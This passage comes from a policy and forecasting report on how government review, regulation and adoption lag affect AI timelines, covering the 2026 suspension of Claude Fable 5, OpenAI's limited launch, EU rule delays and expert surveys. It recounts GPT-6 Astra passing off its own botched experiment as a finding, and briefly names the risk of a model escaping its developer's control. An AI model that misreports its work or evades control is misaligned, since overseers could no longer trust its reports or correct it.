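Every step is voluntary, and this part of the order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one. A forecaster who allowed 30 days for the whole process could therefore be too optimistic even if everyone kept to the schedule.

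The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the review could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part, if the government defined "covered" narrowly, or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

The government came close to meeting the order's deadlines. It had until 2 July to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about software flaws, and launched one in mid-July, about two weeks late. It had until 1 August to design the review, and an official said in August that the design was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The FAA's drone proposal was nearly 11 months late, but the FAA had to write a binding rule in public. The White House only had to agree on an optional procedure with a few companies, and did not publish it.

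### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version for selected users. On 12 June, a US government directive under export-control law barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

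The directive followed a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from using the model to do harm. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about the weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls it narrow and says that other public models could already do what the government had been shown. It also says that the US government and other testers, one of them British, had spent thousands of hours probing the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

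Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't judge whether a full withdrawal was proportionate. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, set conditions in a letter. Anthropic had to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and agree on procedures with the government for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

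The 19 days count as institutional friction after deployment rather than review delay, because Anthropic had not applied for anything. Fable 5 had met every legal requirement on 9 June, and a forecaster who predicted a June release would have been right. A scorer should record the withdrawal separately, as with GM's robotaxis.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 for everyone on 26 June. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had asked for a smaller launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government would approve access one customer at a time. OpenAI began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on X as "bad news" and told employees in a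 memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request had delayed OpenAI's planned launch by at least 12 days. Both companies were delayed by less than three weeks, which is short compared with the other delays in this report. But a few weeks matters more in a market where rivals release new models every few months. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with both Fable and GPT-5.6.

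### Voluntary review or licence?

The White House denies that it approves releases. One official told CNBC that companies take part in testing and meetings voluntarily and alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government had begun to decide who gets early access to the strongest models, and one of them said companies would need explicit approval for their lists of partners. Both accounts appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

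In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that every developer now faces the threat of another export-control directive. OpenAI accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models, and needed the government's consent to widen the launch. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and to a president holding this power without rules from Congress, since an administration could favour a company or a political party by choosing who gets a model first.

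A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models. This weakens Conner's account of OpenAI's motives, because fear of the same treatment can't explain why OpenAI began to cooperate, though it may still explain why the company agreed to a limit it disliked. The best test of the White House's description would be a company releasing a covered model after the government had asked it to wait. If nothing happened to the company, the description would be accurate.

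The order's ban on licensing applies only to the part of the order that sets up the review. The directive to Anthropic relied on existing export-control law. The government can therefore run a voluntary review under one law and still withdraw a model under another.

Whichever description is right, forecasters have no public record to check their predictions against, as they do for the FDA's reviews. The framework for reviewing AI models was final in August, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that in October it was still unclear which models the review covered or who had been allowed to read the framework. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" models but did not name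 the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a late model was waiting for the government or for its own engineers.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the administration planned to exempt lower-cost open models, which anyone can download and run, from the review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework doesn't restrict open models after release. The framework also depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and a source told Axios that China doesn't care about that. Forecasts of American and Chinese release dates therefore need different assumptions about government delay.

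### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, just before one of them did. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

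Those who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that models were already dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to powers the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology instead of blocking its publication.

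The directive against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed. It did not resolve the question, which was about initial release, because Fable 5 had already been public for three days. A directive with the same wording and effect on 8 June, before the release, might have resolved it.

The request to OpenAI fits the wording better, because it came before the launch and kept the public out. But it was a request, and the White House maintains that OpenAI made the decision. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch the case to see whether it met the criteria. The score depends on what "restrict" means:

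| Reading of "restrict" | Result | Slip against the median date, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The government must issue a binding order before release | Unresolved on the cases from June 2026 | Unknown |
| A request that the company obeys is enough | 26 June 2026 | −54 months |

On the looser reading, the event came 16 days after the survey closed. The median expert had given it a 25% chance by 2028, which is less than 1% a month if spread evenly through the end of that year. On this reading, the experts would have expected the event far too late, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines. On the stricter reading, their forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

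Customers could not get either model, so a forecaster who planned a business around the 2030 date would have cared little about the difference. That is a reason to prefer the looser reading when judging delays. The stricter reading is better for judging whether governments have taken on a new legal power, which is closer to what the panel was asked.

### Europe's late rules

The EU, by contrast, passed a law first. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with different rules applying from different dates. From August 2025, makers of general-purpose models had to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, manage risks. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including by restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal. The Act does not require makers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

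The Act's rules for high-risk AI are late. These cover systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, and AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The EU has moved both dates:

| Rules for | Original date | New date | Slip (months) | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk decisions about people | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 | 1.7 |
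| AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 | 1.3 |

Both delays could still change, because the new dates have not arrived. The dates moved mainly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Officials had allowed two years for work that depended on committees they did not control, much as Congress did with drones.

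The late drone rule holds back drone deliveries, but companies can already sell hiring software in Europe, so the delay there lets them keep selling it without the new checks. Forecasting the effect of a regulator's delay therefore requires knowing what the law allows in the meantime.

### Where the American checks stood in December 2026

On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump had reached a new accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to check their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump still opposed a federal law, and Congress was at an impasse.

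The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

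These promises are easy to keep on time. A company can hire an auditor in December and not be audited for years, so a scorer should record the hiring and the first completed audit as separate events. None of the commitments requires a company to wait for an auditor's findings before releasing a model. At the end of 2026, an American company can still legally release a new model without anyone's approval, unless the government issues a directive like the one in June.

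### Models that stay inside the company

Long before a company releases a model, its engineers can use it to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. The table of release times shows roughly how long this period can last. Anthropic worked with its first Claude for most of a year before the public could use it.

The June order barely covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Its 30-day period is counted back from the day a developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company. A developer may ask the NSA to assess a model still in development but doesn't have to. The September accord covers more, because its controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which can happen during a company's own tests. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task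 force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised to announce by 31 December how they will put these controls in place.

Employees may notice problems with a model before anyone outside does. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

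If a company holds back a model because it can't control the model's behavior, the wait is readiness delay, even if a regulator would also have refused permission. The model may have passed every test of ability and still not work well enough to sell. Forecasters who follow only public products will learn of such a model late, while those who hear about its test results may expect customers to have it soon. An employee's doubts are weak evidence of when the model will be ready or released, since forecasters can't tell from them how long a fix would take or whether the company will wait for one.

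## How to adjust AI timelines for institutional delay

An AI company can use a new model in its own research for months before anyone else may buy it, and hospitals may not let the same model work alone for years after that. A forecast that "AI will prescribe medicines by 2030" could therefore refer to any of three dates:

- The ability date is when a working prototype first does the task.
- The sale date is when the system does the task reliably enough to sell.
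- The use date is when approved deployment begins.

The three dates fell within about a year of one another for a chatbot that drafts letters. Software that checks retinas for diabetic damage was approved for sale soon after its decisive trial, but it was still far from widely used five years later.

### How far apart forecasters place the dates

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about several of these dates. One question used a benchmark from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The benchmark measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert.

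The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster chose 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are closer to when a model will have the ability than to when it will be sold. A customer who gave such a model one eight-hour task a day would get through a five-day week without a failure only about 33% of the time (0.8^5).

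Another question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a system on sale that does at least 90% of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10%, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expect it in 2047.

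The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The correction for failures that moved the invented asthma implant's date also applies here. The overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when the probability conditional on arrival this century reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That happens in about 2057 if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

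The experts' date for AGI is twenty years later than their date for eight-hour software tasks, but most of that gap isn't institutional delay, because AGI covers every desk job and the benchmark covers only software. The AGI date also isn't the date when AI will be doing all those jobs, since a system could be on sale everywhere while the law still forbade it to practise medicine alone.

The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI will reach level 8 or higher. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of AGI by 2039, so many of them must expect AI well short of AGI to matter as much as electricity did.

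The panel's forecasts of when AI will gain particular abilities have tended to be too late. The median expert expected the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had done so by the time the institute published the survey, more than four years early. However, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, two more than earlier models had solved between them.

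Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay in 2021 predicting what 2026 would look like. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree with him about what comes next, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They add that most of its predictions about society were wrong even in direction, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. A forecaster who moves the panel's dates for AI ability earlier therefore has no reason to move its dates for AI use by the same amount.

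### The case for slow use

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades. Their argument, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes apart in detail, has five main premises:

1. Tests exaggerate how useful AI is at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recall and leaves out much of what lawyers do.
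2. Developers learn how to make a product reliable mostly from real use. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while driverless cars took more than two decades because each improvement had to prove itself on roads.
3. Where errors can injure people, use has to widen in small steps. A tool from the hospital software company Epic, which predicts the dangerous condition sepsis, looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.
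4. Organisations and laws change slowly even when a product works. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.
5. Better AI can't remove these limits, because they lie outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect AI that improves itself to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people.

The fifth premise matters most, since without it a sufficiently able AI might invalidate the other four. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay written in reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A technology's effects can start slowly for ordinary reasons and still speed up later.

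Second Thoughts suggests two ways AI might speed its own adoption. Companies had to reorganise their work around earlier technologies, but a capable AI might adapt to the way they already work. A company or country that accepts more risk might also out-compete cautious ones, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws.

Texas's early, permissive law on driverless cars couldn't speed up deployment before the cars were ready. Once Waymo's cars were ready, the company expanded to about 15 cities in six years. Permissive rules therefore help most when the product already works, which is closer to being true of medical AI than it was of driverless cars in 2017.

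Office work is better evidence that institutions can adopt AI quickly. The share of American working hours that involved generative AI was between 0.5% and 3.5% in August 2024 and a little under 6% a year later, which is fast growth from a low base. But offices seldom need a regulator's permission to use AI, so we can't infer from their record how fast hospitals will adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. The thesis is about how AI is used rather than what it can do, so only evidence about use can refute it. If several countries allowed a general-purpose model to treat patients alone within two or three years of its first doing so in a trial, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. They also describe their view as partly a prescription, since they want societies to keep people in control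 of AI. Governments may choose otherwise, so a forecaster shouldn't treat that part as a prediction.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Reviewers mark the output against the standards they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

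That doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but capped their output length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. To catch a mistake like that, an employer needs a reviewer who understands the experiment, and that person could probably have run it.

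Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six models. None met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who relied on it would have missed this difference of 17 percentage points. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check themselves would not have solved the problem.

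OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". That could be true of some industries but false of Epoch's work, which includes a lot of open-ended judgement.

Epoch's results support the premise that benchmarks exaggerate usefulness, but they also show how quickly people can start using a model once it is good enough. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Epoch began doing so soon after the model went on sale, without having to involve a regulator or insurer or sign a new contract. Because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, the number of passes stays near zero however good the models get, so the average score is more informative. The top score rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks, although the two rounds may not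 be exactly comparable.

### Where AI may break the older pattern

AI differs from medicines, aircraft and reactors in several ways that could shorten the wait.

A new model needs no factory and can reach existing users within hours. This removes production and delivery delays after approval, but organisations still need time to change how they work.

**Professionals can use unapproved AI under their own licences.** Doctors already consult chatbots that no regulator has approved. This is the widest way around approval, but the time spent checking the AI's work limits the gain. Suppose a radiologist spends 30 minutes on a difficult report and AI drafts it instantly. If checking the draft takes ten minutes, the radiologist can finish at most three times as many reports, however good the AI becomes, until it is allowed to work alone.

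Developers can also improve AI after release and correct every copy at once, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut. This advantage shrinks under rules that assume a fixed product. If a developer releases a better model every few months and a review takes 10 to 20 months, the approved model will usually be several versions old.

AI could also speed up approval by preparing evidence and applications. To estimate how much time this might save, a forecaster can separate the paperwork from the waiting. In the Swedish mammography trial, enrolment and the wait for missed cancers to appear took 44 of the 57 months, so instant analysis and writing would have saved at most the other 13, or 23%. In the FDA's fiscal 2024 device reviews, companies that answered every question overnight would still have waited the 171 days that the agency itself took. Regulators might also work faster with AI,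 but they might receive many more applications.

AI research inside a laboratory needs no permit, which is the clearest break with the older pattern. A small team from METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with AI assistance accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

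The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. At 1.1 times, a year's progress takes 11 months, and at 2.9 times it takes about four. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

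AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cites company figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, but not how much it helps them.

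Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest, because researchers can quickly check whether a change improves a model. Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. If Patel is right, the premise that developers must learn from real use is weakest in AI research, which needs no permit.

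Liability and government orders could also lengthen the wait. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice is responsible for the result, but when software acts alone, someone has to accept liability for its errors. The maker of the retina software did, which was unusual. Governments can stop a general-purpose model within days, as happened with Fable 5. That order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so even research that needs no permit can be disrupted. A later halt could last longer than Fable 5's 19 days, so it is better to include a small chance of an interruption of unknown length in a forecast than to add 19 days to every release.

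### One model, three uses

Suppose that in January 2027 a laboratory finishes an invented model that can do a day's AI research, a day's office work and a day of prescribing medicines. The ability date is the same for all three, but the use dates are years apart. Following the procedure for correcting a promised date, the forecaster looks up each stage separately:

| | Research inside the laboratory | Office work | Prescribing without a doctor |
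|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness delay | None | 2 to 11 months of the company's own testing | 24 to 57 months to collect evidence |
| Review delay | None | None required | 10 to 20 months |
| Post-approval lag | None | 33 months to reach 37% of workers | 36 to 68 months to secure payment |
| Use date | January 2027 | December 2029 to September 2030 | November 2032 to February 2039 |

The laboratory's engineers can start work with the model on the day they finish it, so a forecaster adds nothing to the ability date.

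For office work, the testing times come from earlier general releases, and the 33 months run from ChatGPT's launch to August 2025. The dates in the table are for widespread use, since the first ordinary customer would have the model in 2027. They may be too late, because many workers already have an app that the developer can update. They may also be too early as estimates of when economic effects appear, since workers may use AI for only a few tasks.

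The prescribing estimate assumes that the maker must take the FDA's route for high-risk devices and get a public insurer to pay. The evidence times come from the mammography trial and depend on whether buyers want only a workload result or also a count of missed disease. The review times are the averages for first decisions in fiscal 2024 and for approvals in early 2026. One payment time is how long the retina software took, and the other is the median in Sexton and colleagues' study.

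Few products are fastest or slowest at every stage, so the true date is more likely to fall in the middle of the range. The range also leaves out the chance that the product never wins approval. Some evidence could arrive faster than it did for mammograms. If none of 3,000 patients is harmed, the rate of harm is probably below one in 1,000, and a busy service could see that many patients in weeks. That would quickly reveal dangerous drug combinations, but not the strokes that follow years of badly treated blood pressure.

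If the model drove a taxi instead, most of the wait would be for the technology to be ready. If it needed ten years, as Google's cars did, the first customer would ride in early 2037. A newcomer could learn from Waymo's experience, although Tesla's small fleet suggests that catching up is slow.

### Which date each current forecast concerns

Most of the striking forecasts published in November 2026 are about what AI will be able to do. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

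In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about how soon AI could outdo every human expert. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, covers an even earlier forecast by Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback.

| Who | Forecast | Date it concerns |
|---|---|---|
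| Christiano | One chance in three of superintelligence within a year, if nothing slows AI down | Ability |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated in 2027, slightly more likely than not | Ability, inside laboratories |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Ability |
| Erdil | About 20% for the same event | Ability |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Ability |
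| Expert panel | Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030 | Ability, at a stated reliability |
| Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | Ability or use, depending on the meaning |
| Expert panel | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Sale |
| Expert panel | 70% that AI is at least as important as electricity by 2040 | Use |

None of these is a forecast of when a regulator will let AI drive, prescribe drugs or perform surgery alone. Estimating that date requires adding the waiting times for that use.

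Institutional delay explains little of the difference between Patel's forecast of 2030 and the panel's of 2050. The panel's definition of AGI requires only that the system be on sale, and companies have usually released finished models within a year. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do, particularly once it can do AI research. Kokotajlo and Patel expect progress to speed up enormously. Erdil doubts that AI could get so much more out of a fixed supply of computing power and real data, and thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. The panel also answered in the spring, six months before METR published its assessment.

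Differences in definition explain some of the other disagreements. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that AI has "almost" reached AGI. Under Mollick's definition, AI only has to match most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which leaves out most actual jobs because they also involve dealing with people and the physical world. The panel requires AI to beat top professionals in every desk occupation, so both can be right under their own definitions.

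### What slow approval does to forecasts of risk

Slow approval delays AI's economic effects much more than it delays what laboratories can build. Suppose a laboratory needs 48 months to develop a model that can prescribe drugs, and gathering evidence, passing review and arranging payment take another 70. If AI doubles the laboratory's speed, the model arrives two years sooner, but the total wait falls by only about a fifth, from 118 months to 94. As research speeds up, institutional delay makes up a larger share of the wait.

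How much delay to add to a forecast of harm depends on where the harm would arise. Injuries from software that treats patients or drives on its own can't become common before the software is in use. Misuse by the public can begin on the day of release. A model could escape its developer's control, or help to build a dangerous successor, before anyone outside the developer has used it, so a forecaster should add no approval time when forecasting that risk.

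Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies have time to respond because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That reasoning works well for hospitals and roads, but less well inside an AI laboratory, where the people who develop a model also deploy it. They also think controlling AI doesn't look especially hard, but the new controls that the leading American companies promised in September 2026 suggest the problem is not yet solved.

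According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as its models improving at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but find it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

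Few of the signs the public watches would have revealed this. The number of AI doctors, the share of office hours and the count of approved devices all depend on when AI is put to use, so they could stay low while the laboratories' models improve quickly. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous ability is far away. Measurements from inside the companies are better evidence, so Anthropic's redactions are a problem for forecasters as well as regulators.

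A government could change this by requiring laboratories to get permission before using powerful models in their own research. No American law required this at the end of 2026, so the forecaster should assign such a rule a probability rather than count it as an existing delay.
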